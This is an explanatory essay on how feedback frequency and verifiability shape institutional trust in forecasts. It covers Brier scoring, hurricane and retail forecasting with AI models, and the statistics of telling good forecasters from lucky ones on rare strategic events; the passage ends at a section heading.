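# Feedback, Verifiability and Institutional Trust in Forecasts

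## What is a track record, and why would trust depend on one?

A track record is a set of forecasts that someone wrote down in advance and later compared with what happened. Weather services keep long track records, and people act on weather forecasts every day without much thought. Governments weighing a war or an alliance seldom have a similar record, and they seldom rely on forecasts, whether made by people or machines. One explanation is that people come to trust a forecaster by seeing whether the forecasts come true, and too few strategic forecasts can be checked this way.

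A probability forecast states how likely an event is, as a number between 0 and 100%. One forecast might give a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, and another a 70% chance that a new arms treaty will hold for twenty years.

American forecasters define "rain" precisely enough that a gauge can show whether it fell. In the National Weather Service's *Anatomy of a Forecast*, the percentage is the chance that at least 0.01 inch of rain or melted snow will fall at any given point in the forecast area, usually a county, over a period that is normally twelve hours. The forecast therefore resolves, meaning that people can tell whether it came true, by the next evening, and by then the next forecast is out. With two periods a day, a single gauge records about 730 outcomes a year. The service has issued these probabilities nationwide since 1966, according to the American Meteorological Society's *Probability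 of precipitation (POP)*.

The treaty forecast will take twenty years to resolve, if it ever does. A forecast about New START, the last agreement to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, would be hard to score even now. The treaty took effect in February 2011, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, and expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Suppose that in 2011 an analyst had given it an 80% chance of holding until it expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to PBS's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending data, but promised to respect the caps. The United States considered the suspension legally invalid. In the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation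 of the New START Treaty* (2025), American officials were confident that Russia had done nothing large-scale above the limits in 2024, but thought it "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" for part of the year. They could not determine whether Russia had complied, and acknowledged that even renewed inspections would have left some doubt about the exact count. Russia could count the forecast as correct, an American official could count it as wrong, and someone else might think the treaty stopped holding when inspections ended in 2020.

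The two forecasts differ in feedback frequency, which is how many outcomes that bear on a forecaster's skill become known in a given time. They also differ in verifiability, which is how far people with different interests can agree, from the available evidence, on whether a forecast came true. A question can be slow to resolve and still fairly easy to verify. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored experts' forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and had to wait until 2022 for the last answers. To check that a question is clear, they use a "clairvoyance test", by which someone who could see the future should be able to answer the question without asking what it means. Their nuclear question required an official declaration and at least one verifiable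 test explosion. They still conceded that "formally declared nuclear power" left room for argument, and checked how much the scores changed when they recoded disputed cases.

Trust is hard to observe. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on how people work with automated systems, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. An institution relies on a forecast when it acts differently because of it, such as by closing a port, ordering more stock or declining to sign an agreement. An operator may trust a machine and still leave it switched off because there is no time to engage it or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. People can also rely on a system too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground, while operators in some paper mills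 rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Someone has to measure a forecaster's skill to know whether an institution is right to rely on its forecasts.

### Scoring a probability

A single probability is almost impossible to mark right or wrong. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and it stays dry, they can point to the other 30%. The remedy is to score many forecasts together, usually with the measure that Brier (1950) proposed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters had learned to hedge or to "play" whatever scoring system their superiors used, and he wanted a score that would give them no reason to do either.

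The Brier score takes the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), squares it, and averages the squares over all the forecasts. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and anyone who says 50% every time gets 0.25. Here are ten invented days, on three of which it rained:

| Days | Forecast of rain | Outcome | Squared gap per day | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
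| 3 | 90% | rain | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 90% | dry | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 10% | dry | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The sum is 0.90, so the score is 0.09. Nearly all of it comes from one confident miss. Someone who said 30% every day would have scored 0.21. Brier's example also had ten rain forecasts and three wet days. He reported 0.19 for the forecaster and 0.42 for a constant 30%. His formula counted the gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so its scores ran from 0 to 2. Halving his figures to match today's scale gives 0.095 and 0.21.

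A little algebra shows why hedging does not pay. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is p but announces q. By her own lights she should expect a score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

She cannot change p(1 − p), and the other term is zero only if she announces what she believes. If she thinks 70% and says 100% to look decisive, her expected score worsens from 0.21 to 0.30. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". Statisticians call a score "proper" when a forecaster does best, in expectation, by announcing what she believes.

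One number still hides a good deal. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, set out a way of splitting it that goes back to Murphy in 1973:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination.

Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind happen. For yes-or-no questions, it equals the base rate times one minus the base rate. If it rains on three days in ten, uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, the same as the score of the person who said 30% every day. In a desert where it rains one day in a hundred, it is about 0.01. A forecaster there could say "1%" every day and get an excellent score without any insight, which is a reason to be careful with scores on rare events such as wars.

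Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so events given a 70% probability should happen about 70% of the time. In the example, it rained on three of the four "90%" days, or 75%, and on none of the six "10%" days. Miscalibration is the squared gap between probability and frequency, averaged over all the days: 0.4 × (0.90 − 0.75)² + 0.6 × (0.10 − 0)² = 0.015.

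Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The formula measures how far the frequency of rain in each group of days is from the overall base rate: 0.4 × (0.75 − 0.30)² + 0.6 × (0 − 0.30)² = 0.135. The sum 0.21 + 0.015 − 0.135 is again 0.09.

A forecast of 30% every day would have been perfectly calibrated here, but it would not have helped anyone choose a day for a picnic. Discrimination gives a decision-maker a reason to treat one day differently from another, while calibration lets her take the numbers at face value. Poor calibration is also easier to correct than poor discrimination, at least in principle. If the forecaster had said 75% and 0% instead of 90% and 10%, the score would have dropped to 0.075. Four days are too few to justify adjusting a forecaster's probabilities, and how many would be enough is a statistical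 question.

Splitting the Brier score into parts such as calibration and discrimination assumes that the same kind of event recurs. Merkle and Hartman give the examples of daily rain and monthly forecasts of conflict between two particular countries. The split works poorly when the questions are mixed, as in their test case, a four-year geopolitical tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. It had hundreds of questions on topics including elections, regime changes, financial markets and infectious disease. The "base rate" across such a list is how often the first-listed answer turned out to be true, which doesn't correspond to the frequency of any real kind of event, and relabelling the answers changes the calibration and discrimination figures. Merkle and Hartman therefore average over many possible labellings. The overall Brier score is much less affected by mixing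 questions than its parts are.

### Where skill comes from

A score shows how well someone has forecast, but not how people get good at forecasting. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to settle when an expert's intuition deserves belief. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuition is flawed, while Klein had spent much of his admiring the snap decisions of fire commanders. To their surprise, they mostly agreed, and they concluded that skilled intuition needs two things.

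Expert intuition needs an environment with stable links between the cues a person can notice and what happens next. The expert need not be able to name the cues. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could spot infants with dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive, but at first could not explain how. Interviewers then went through particular cases with them and identified a set of signs, some of them new to the medical literature.

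It also needs a chance to learn those links, through prolonged practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Rapid feedback can still mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected the patients he had suspected, and each check seemed to prove him right.

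An environment can be regular without being certain. Kahneman and Klein count poker and warfare as regular because better moves in both reliably raise the chance of success. They consider long-range political forecasting, like picking individual stocks, to be a close approximation of a "zero-validity" environment, where no cue helps predict the outcome. If the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, they argue, the twentieth century would surely have gone differently, but nobody could say how. Their evidence is Philip Tetlock's earlier study of expert political judgment, in which specialists did no better than attentive newspaper readers. That study does not establish their conclusion, because it dealt mainly with events one to five years ahead. Tetlock and colleagues have since pointed out that it had no data on whether forecasting is futile beyond that.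 When Kahneman and Klein wrote, it was an open question whether the distant political future is unpredictable or only poorly studied.

An intelligence analyst may know a great deal about a conflict and learn quickly whether this week's judgments were right, but feedback on the same analyst's long-term judgments is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Confidence earned on short-term work then carries over to long-term work, and neither the analyst nor the people listening can easily see where the skill ends. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is normal among professionals. They consider an expert's confidence an unreliable guide to whether the expert is right.

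### Being good and being known to be good

Kahneman and Klein are mostly concerned with how a person becomes skilled. Feedback also lets other people find out who is skilled. The philosopher Alvin Goldman discusses this in *Experts* (2001), an essay on how a layperson can choose between rival experts. A layperson cannot check an expert's reasoning, but some claims that only an expert can judge today will be plain to anyone later. Goldman's example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. An ordinary person in 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will know. If someone keeps making such claims and keeps turning out to be right, onlookers can infer that she has some special way of knowing, even if they never learn what it is. Goldman thinks that such track records may be the best evidence a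 novice can get, but he adds that novices often cannot get it. A juror, for example, has no opportunity to look up how often each expert witness has been right before.

Learning a skill and proving it to others require different kinds of feedback. A nurse can learn from cases that nobody wrote down, and she only has to convince herself. For a track record to show her skill, someone must have written down her judgments before the test results came back, and the people she wants to persuade must accept those results, including people who would rather she were wrong. A fixed formula can build up an excellent record even though it learns nothing from its successes and failures.

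Machines can become skilled without leaving a public record of it, which further separates gaining skill from demonstrating it. Some rely on theory. An astronomer's program can calculate the date of an eclipse in 2130 from the laws of motion, with no feedback from 2130, and people believe it partly because past eclipses have occurred when predicted. Others use data from elsewhere. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared expert judgment with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in 8, and there was no real difference in 65. The rules did better mainly because they applied weak cues consistently. Kahneman and Klein note that building such rules requires, among other things, a measurable outcome and a body of similar cases.

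Today's AI forecasters draw on much more material. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, such a system is usually a leading language model inside a program that takes it through a long research process before it gives a probability. Suppose one of these systems has learned from a few centuries of diplomatic history and can judge which treaties will last, while another writes equally fluent memos but has no such ability. Both give the treaty an 85% chance of lasting. A minister reading both memos has no outcome to show her which system is better, and she can't benefit from the better system's skill until she can tell the two apart.

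Reliability matters more as more people take advice from machines. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that language models already give both personal and highly specialised advice, so their reliability strongly affects the choices people make. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) considers future AI that could do almost all economically useful work and would change how a society makes its forecasts.

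### The argument in four premises

Strategic advice means recommendations on rare, high-stakes choices such as war, treaties or long-range policy. There is an argument that machines cannot earn trust as strategic advisers in time.

1. Institutions rely on machine advice in high-stakes matters only if the machine has a track record on that kind of question.
2. A track record needs many outcomes that people learn soon and agree on.
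3. Strategic outcomes are rare, slow and disputed.
4. Neither a record on other questions nor any other evidence can stand in for the missing record.

So a machine cannot earn trust in its strategic advice before an institution needs that advice.

Premise 1 is a claim about how institutions behave, so we can test it against history. If an institution relied on a machine with no track record in a serious matter, that would be evidence against the premise. If an institution ignored a machine with an excellent record, that would not, because under the premise a record is necessary but may not be sufficient. The second case is still a concern for anyone who hopes to win a government's trust by building a record.

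Premise 2 combines number, speed and agreement, which can fail separately. American presidential elections, for example, usually have a result that nearly everyone accepts, but only happen every four years. Whether Premise 3 holds depends partly on how people word their questions. "Will the treaty hold for twenty years?" is vague and takes decades to answer, while "Will both sides exchange data in March?" can be answered quickly and clearly. A forecaster could answer hundreds of these small questions while the large one stays open, and people would then dispute whether success on the small ones is evidence about the large one.

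That dispute falls under premise 4. Premise 1 describes a habit of institutions, which could change. Premise 4 adds that institutions are right to require a track record, because nothing else could give them good reason to believe the machine. Without this distinction, premise 4 would be redundant, since premise 1, read literally, already rules out reliance without a record. If premise 4 is false, a ministry that insists on a record is ignoring other evidence it could use. Lee and See find that people base trust in automation on its performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose for which its designers built it. A track record is direct evidence only of performance. Goldman considers whether other experts agree, provided they aren't merely repeating one another, and whether the adviser has a stake in the answer. Kahneman and Klein would ask how regular the environment is and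 what chance the adviser has had to learn it. Premise 4 is true only if none of these other grounds, alone or in combination, could give an institution good reason to believe the machine.

The conclusion also depends on when it is drawn. A ministry could store a machine's twenty-year forecasts today and check them in 2046. It would then know something about how good that machine was, but by that time it would have replaced the machine many times and made the decisions the forecasts were meant to inform without relying on them.

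## Why are weather and logistics forecasts relied on?

Weather services also replace their forecasting models, but they can usually tell soon whether a new one is good, and shops can tell even sooner. Both use forecasts that come due every day, and the people who rely on them can look up how far off the last ones were. This fits the idea that institutions rely on a machine once it has a track record. However, forecasting weather or grocery demand differs from forecasting wars in other ways, some of which might explain the difference in reliance just as well.

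### Checking a storm forecast

The US National Hurricane Center issues a forecast every six hours for each tropical storm in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. Each forecast gives the storm's position and strongest winds at eight times, from 12 hours to five days ahead. After the season, staff compare the forecasts with the "best track", their own reconstruction of each storm's path and strength. For 2025 they had 240 Atlantic and 298 Pacific forecasts to check, according to *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). Two days ahead, the Atlantic forecasts missed the storm's centre by an average of 53.4 nautical miles, or about 99 km. Under a 1993 federal law, the Hurricane Center has to report that average against a yearly target, and it narrowly missed the 2025 target of 52 nautical miles.

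Whether 99 km is good depends on what someone could have managed without any expertise. Forecasters use two simple baselines. Persistence assumes that present conditions will continue, and climatology assumes whatever is usual for the place and time of year. For storm tracks the centre combines them in a model called CLIPER5, which works from the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms and has no information about the surrounding atmosphere. Skill is the percentage by which a forecast improves on the baseline:

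skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error.

Two days ahead, skill in the Atlantic was 72%, which implies that the baseline missed by roughly 190 nautical miles.

A baseline also shows whether a bad year was the forecasters' fault. In 2025, their errors in forecasting Atlantic wind speed 60 hours to five days ahead were 40 to 50% above the five-year average. But the baseline's errors were up to 90% above their own average, and skill stayed close to its all-time high. An unusually large share of the forecasts that year involved storms that strengthened very fast.

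The best track is partly a matter of judgment, and the institution that makes the forecasts also makes the best track. Its analysts smooth out short wobbles, so they may place a storm five or ten miles from where its eye was at a given hour. That difference is small compared with the average Atlantic forecast miss five days ahead, which was 162 nautical miles. Two analysts who disagreed about a wobble would still agree on roughly how far such a forecast missed.

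Everyday weather forecasts face the same test more often. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 states, estimates the current state of the atmosphere by combining an earlier short forecast with about 60 million observations from satellites, aircraft, ships, buoys and other instruments (ECMWF, 2025). The next forecast starts from this estimate, and researchers also use it to score forecasts made days before.

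When meteorologists adopt a new model, the old model's scores don't measure the new one's accuracy. They therefore test the new model on past weather from years it was not trained on, giving it only the data available before each forecast. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026), Alet, Andersson and colleagues describe doing this for Google DeepMind's cyclone model. They settled the design using storms from 2022, then tested the model on storms from 2023 to 2025, retraining it for each test year only on data up to the end of the previous year. This is possible because weather archives hold the measurements that a forecaster would have had at the time. A language model tested on past political events, by contrast, may have been trained on text that reports the outcomes.

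Rerunning a model on past cases can still overstate its accuracy. In the published *Peer Review File*, one of the paper's referees described separately checking live forecasts from a version of the DeepMind model and finding them "significantly harder" than the standard tests. The model still predicted how strong storms would become better than existing models did.

### AI models in official use

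Conventional weather models solve the equations of physics on a supercomputer, while AI models learn from decades of records how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another. According to Human Progress' *Weather forecasting steps forward with Europe's new AI system*, ECMWF tested an experimental AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), for 18 months and found it about 20% more accurate on key predictions than the best conventional methods. ECMWF made it operational on 25 February 2025 and kept the physics model running alongside, so users could compare the two on the same days. On 1 July it added a version that produces 51 slightly different forecasts at a time to show the range of possibilities. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that the AI system's errors up to 15 days ahead are 5 to 15% lower than the physics model's for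 most variables. In comments ECMWF published, member states welcomed the verification figures it had given them "to help users build trust".

The Hurricane Center adopted AI models even faster. DeepMind began publishing live forecasts from its cyclone model in June 2025. Dan Brown, the Hurricane Center's operations chief, told AFP that his forecasters started using AI models in operations late that month. In 2026 they added DeepMind's model to some of their consensus aids, which average the output of several models, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Forecasters usually take years to refine a new model after introducing it, according to Meszaros's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026).

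So during the 2025 season the forecasters were using a model with at most a few months of live forecasts behind it, and their main evidence came from tests. Wallace Hogsett, the centre's science officer, says in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that staff and partners verified the AI tools before using any of them for operational decisions. Alet and colleagues report that, on past storms, the DeepMind model's five-day forecasts were off by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The model's forecasts were about as accurate as the ensemble's forecasts made a day later.

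The Hurricane Center began relying on a machine in life-and-death matters when the machine had almost no track record. This seems to conflict with premise 1, that institutions wait for a track record. Premise 1 could still hold if reruns over past storms count as a track record, but then premise 4, that nothing can substitute for live outcomes, would be false for weather.

Live results have since supported the decision. According to figures from Hogsett's agency, the model's track forecasts in 2025 were slightly better than the official ones from 12 to 72 hours ahead in the Atlantic, and better from two to five days ahead in the eastern Pacific. His assurance that the official forecast surpasses any individual model therefore needs qualifying. The meteorologist Michael Lowry reported in WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that, up to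 6 September 2026, DeepMind's track forecasts were more accurate than the official ones by as much as 30% at five days, while the two were about level on storm strength.

James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center, compiled the 2026 figures. He is also a co-author of the DeepMind paper, as are Cangialosi and Martinez, who wrote the centre's own verification report. In many fields, this overlap would be a good reason to discount the result. Here, outsiders can recalculate the figures because DeepMind publishes its forecasts as it makes them and thousands of people can see where a hurricane comes ashore.

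A model that forecasts one variable well may forecast another badly. ECMWF's AI model is substantially better than its physics model at predicting a storm's path, but Lowry calls its forecasts of storm strength "absolutely atrocious", worse than simple climatology. The AI model's grid is too coarse to resolve a storm's inner core. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* describes a second AI system that learns the first one's typical errors and corrects them. In tests on 2025 storms, it cut the error by a factor of three. ECMWF's developers could find the fault and test a remedy within about a year because they could measure the error for every storm.

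Forecasters have also not handed the forecast over to the models. Brown told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, and that no algorithm analyses live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's present structure. Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, is an example of the first problem. DeepMind's model had the smallest average track error, but its forecasts jumped about before settling on an eastward shift, while the official forecast moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had found the right track sooner. The centre knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because officials deciding whether to evacuate a coast cannot change their minds every six hours.

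Combining forecasts makes it easier to begin relying on a new one, because a forecaster can give an unfamiliar model a small weight and raise it as results come in. Alet and colleagues simulated adding their model to the centre's usual average of track models, and the average improved by 28%. For storm strength the gain was only 6%, and physics models still contributed a good deal. A cabinet can also read a machine-written memo alongside others, but it must still make a yes-or-no decision about whether to sign a treaty.

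### The daily loop in a shop

Suppose a supermarket's software forecasts on Monday that one branch will sell 40 loaves of rye bread on Wednesday, and orders 44 to leave a margin. The tills record 37 sales by Wednesday night, so the forecast was out by three. The obvious baseline is last Wednesday's figure, say 33, which would have been out by four. The software's error was 25% smaller than the baseline's, so its skill was 25% by the formula that hurricane forecasters use. One such comparison proves nothing, but forecasts are checked against sales for every product in every branch, and the next order depends on the result.

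The outcome is less certain than it looks because tills record sales, not demand. If all 44 loaves had sold by noon, the data would show only that demand was at least 44, and a buyer and a software supplier could disagree about how bad the forecast had been. This problem is manageable for bread, since some is left over on most days, but it is worse for goods that often sell out.

The best-known public test of retail forecasting is the M5 competition of 2020, described in *M5 accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2022). Entrants forecast daily sales of 3,049 Walmart products in ten American stores for the next 28 days. Counting each product in each store separately, that made more than 850,000 outcomes. The winner, a South Korean undergraduate who combined several machine-learning models, had an error 22.4% lower than the best standard statistical method. His forecasts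 could be judged against actual sales, without considering his qualifications. Only 7.5% of the 5,507 teams beat that standard method, and the gains were much smaller for individual products than for totals across stores and departments.

M5 entrants trained their models on Walmart's own sales history, but newer systems can skip that step. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that Amazon researchers trained in advance on many kinds of data, so that it can forecast a series that was not in its training data. It outperformed other pretrained models on three public collections of test problems. A retailer can try such a system on last month's sales in an afternoon and start checking its forecasts against real sales the next day.

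Fast feedback is not enough to make people trust a forecast, since supply-chain planners often change the numbers their software proposes. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies where planners could make such changes. On average the changes improved accuracy in three of the companies. Large changes helped most, presumably because planners make them when they have information the software lacks, such as a coming promotion. Small changes often reduced accuracy. Many upward changes did too, which suggests that planners were too optimistic about sales.

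Planners' adjustments to software forecasts look less useful now that more data is available. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. They found that adjustments improved accuracy for only just over half of the products, and they saw little sign that planners were making good use of information the software lacked.

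Part of the trouble may be that planners see how accurate the final forecast was, but not whether their change improved it. To check that, the company has to store the software's original forecast and score both. Even a fair comparison may not persuade people to rely on the software. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports experiments in which people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it over a human, even when they had seen it do better. They forgave a person's mistakes more readily than a machine's. Frequent outcomes therefore provide more evidence that an accurate algorithm works, but also show people more of its mistakes.

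The planners still rely on the software. They start from its number, and they have no time to invent thousands of their own.

### Thinner feedback at the same institutions

Weather services also make forecasts that are harder to check. Comparing these with their easily checked forecasts is better than comparing weather forecasts with war forecasts, because the staff, the instruments and the habit of scoring forecasts are the same.

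A seasonal outlook covers about three months, so each place provides four separate outcomes a year. ECMWF called its seasonal skill "modest" in 2025, partly because the tropical Pacific had no strong El Niño or La Niña, the warm and cool phases that make some seasons easier to predict. Forecasts for two to six weeks ahead are also difficult. In late 2026 ECMWF began running an AI model for that range, AIFS-SUBS, which so far matches the skill of its physics-based counterpart. Snell (2026) explains in *AIFS-SUBS* that skill at this range comes largely from events that happen only a few times a year, such as sudden warming high above the Arctic. One year of forecasts is therefore too little to judge by. The developers left 2007 to 2011 out of the training data so they could test the model on those five years. The model is still experimental, and ECMWF warns users to read its fourth-week forecasts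 as shifts in probability. ECMWF has also set up a contest, *AI Weather Quest* (2026), endorsed by the World Meteorological Organization, in which teams from several countries submit AI forecasts for the same range.

The institution is more cautious where it has fewer outcomes to check its forecasts against. But the atmosphere also loses most of the information in its starting state after about two weeks. Longer forecasts are therefore harder to get right as well as harder to check, and either difficulty could explain the caution.

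Rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots within 24 hours, separates the two a little better. It is uncommon, but forecasters learn within a day whether it happened. There were 23 episodes in the Atlantic in 2025, about 10% of all forecasts. The Hurricane Center pools three seasons to get enough cases. It scores forecasts by dividing correct warnings by the sum of correct warnings, false alarms and missed events, so a forecaster who always says "no" scores zero. DeepMind's model scored 0.5, compared with just under 0.3 for the leading operational models, although it gave a high probability in very few cases.

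Forecasters relied on AI models for a major hurricane only about four months after they began using them. In October 2025, Hurricane Melissa strengthened rapidly and struck Jamaica as a Category 5 hurricane. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) credits the company's model with helping the centre predict the strengthening and the landfall. Hogsett agrees that the AI models were valuable early on, but he warns against judging a tool by one storm and adds that older models did better on others. The forecasters had already seen the model perform on ordinary storms, which obey the same physics as very violent ones and are measured with the same instruments. It is much less clear which ordinary events an analyst could use to test whether a system can foresee a major war.

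### Other explanations for the contrast

The table compares six kinds of forecast. Outside weather and retail, the entries are rough judgments.

| Domain | Outcomes per year | Delay | Agreement on outcomes | Observed reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Hundreds per place | Hours to two weeks | High | Routine, including evacuations |
| Retail demand | Hundreds per product and store | Days to weeks | High unless stock runs out | Routine, with frequent overrides |
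| Epidemics | About 50 weekly counts per region; new pandemics are rare | Weeks | Fair; agencies revise counts | Patchy |
| Elections | One national vote every few years per country | Days to months | Usually high | Campaigns and investors, seldom governments |
| Wars | A few new ones worldwide | Months to years | Fair on outbreak, poor on who won | Occasional |
| Long-range policy | Almost none | Decades | Low | Rare |

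Reliance on forecasts falls roughly as feedback decreases. Climate projections are an exception, since governments act on them decades before anyone can check them. The bigger problem is that several other things in the table change along with feedback, which makes it hard to tell how much feedback itself matters.

The most obvious explanation is that weather and demand are predictable. The atmosphere follows known laws, and tomorrow's bread sales look much like last week's. Perhaps institutions rely on these forecasts simply because they are good, and frequent outcomes are a by-product of working with things that repeat. Share prices help to separate the effect of predictability from that of frequent feedback. They provide undisputed outcomes every trading day, but feedback cannot create skill where there is nothing to learn, as Kahneman and Klein's example of stock-picking illustrates.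 Feedback does let users see how far the skill extends. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), who scored forecasts of American COVID-19 deaths, found errors three to five times as large at 20 weeks as at one week. A health department with those figures could use the short forecasts and ignore the long ones, whereas a foreign ministry has no comparable error figures for forecasts about treaties.

The small loss from each error might also explain the difference, although hurricane forecasts are evidence against this. A shop that orders too much bread loses a few pounds. In the standard model, a precaution that costs C and prevents a loss L is worth taking whenever the probability of the event is above C/L. Someone who follows this rule thousands of times will come out ahead despite many wasted precautions, and can see this in the accounts. A government that faces one decision about war may be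 ruined before it can make enough decisions for the gains to outweigh the losses. But officials rely on hurricane forecasts even though evacuating a coast is expensive and failing to evacuate can kill hundreds of people.

Weather forecasts only occasionally become political. In September 2019, President Trump insisted that Hurricane Dorian threatened Alabama. The local weather office publicly contradicted him, and its parent agency then issued an unsigned statement taking his side. Dorian moved up the Atlantic coast and did not hit Alabama. The forecasters faced real pressure, but within days the storm's path had settled who was right, whereas a disputed forecast about an alliance can remain useful to both sides for years.

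A hurricane forecast may prompt an evacuation, which changes how many people the storm kills but not its path, so forecasters can still compare the predicted path with the actual one. Shoppers and rival supermarkets react to forecasts somewhat more than the weather does, and people who hear an alarming epidemic forecast may stay at home and make it wrong. An enemy has good reason to do the unexpected once he learns what his opponent expects. Also, if a government reinforces its border after a warning and no attack comes, it cannot easily tell whether the forecast was mistaken or the troops deterred the attack.

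## How many outcomes does it take to show that a forecaster is good?

Even if every strategic forecast resolved cleanly, with no deterrence to confuse the result and no dispute over what happened, there might still be too few outcomes to show who forecasts well. *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2021) ranks past accuracy as the best predictor of future accuracy, ahead of traits such as numerical reasoning and the habit of revising one's beliefs in small steps. But a short record is mostly luck, and a little algebra shows how long a record must be before skill outweighs luck.

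### Telling two forecasters apart

Take two invented forecasters, Anna and Ben. Anna always states the true chance of an event, p. Ben is off by d, so he says p + d. Write y for the outcome, 1 or 0. On one question, Ben's Brier score minus Anna's is

(p + d − y)² − (p − y)² = d² + 2d(p − y).

On average y equals p, so the last term averages zero and Anna's advantage averages d² per question. But on any single question, the last term can be much larger than d² in size. Its standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies, is 2d√(p(1 − p)).

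Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and Anna forecasts 50% while Ben forecasts 60%. If the event happens, Ben's Brier score is better than Anna's by 0.09. If it doesn't, his score is worse by 0.11. Anna's advantage averages 0.01 per event, but on any single event it is 0.10 above or below that average.

Averaging over n independent questions leaves her advantage the same and divides the swings by √n. Statisticians usually want no more than a 5% risk of announcing a difference between two equally good forecasters, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. To meet both standards, the advantage must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times the standard deviation of the average. Solving for n gives

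n = 4 × 2.8² × p(1 − p)/d² ≈ 31.4 × p(1 − p)/d².

For Anna and Ben this comes to 784 questions. A weather service with a hundred rain gauges and two forecasts a day would have that many outcomes in four days, if the gauges were independent. An analyst who answered twenty independent strategic questions a year would need 39 years. After the first twenty questions, Ben would be ahead of Anna about a quarter of the time and tied with her about a sixth of the time.

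People who score real forecasts don't know the true chances, but they can estimate both the average gap and its spread from the scores. The formula is for working out beforehand whether a comparison could plausibly succeed.

### Rare events

Now suppose the true chance is 1% and Ben says 2%. He is off by only one percentage point, but his estimate is twice the true risk, and a government that believed him might spend its money quite differently. The formula gives about 3,100 trials, in which the event would happen about 31 times.

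A test based on the likelihood ratio needs fewer trials. To calculate the ratio, we divide the probability that Anna gave to what happened in each trial by the probability that Ben gave to it, then multiply the results together. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) draws on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem that no other test with the same risk of a false alarm is better than this one at deciding between two fully specified hypotheses. Each trial without the event multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01, and each event halves it. If Anna is right, the logarithm of the ratio rises by an average of 0.0031 per trial, so it takes about 960 trials for its expected value to correspond to a ratio of 20 to 1. Even then, the ratio would fall short of 20 to 1 in about half of all such runs.

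The likelihood ratio requires fewer outcomes partly because of this looser standard and partly because anyone using it this way assumes that either Anna or Ben is exactly right. Anyone comparing their Brier scores instead has to rule out a true chance of 1.5%, at which the two scores would be equal on average.

If the event is nuclear war and each trial is a year, neither method is much use. No country used a nuclear weapon in war in the eighty years after 1945. That record favours a forecaster who says 1% a year over one who says 2% by about 2.25 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 would take nearly three centuries without a nuclear war, and the Brier comparison would require about 31 nuclear wars. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such risks, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for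 long-run outcomes are hard to find.

These calculations also use the same risk for every year, though hardly anyone believes the risk is constant. A minister would want to know whether this year is unusually dangerous, and eighty quiet years are little evidence of which adviser could tell her.

### Outcomes that move together

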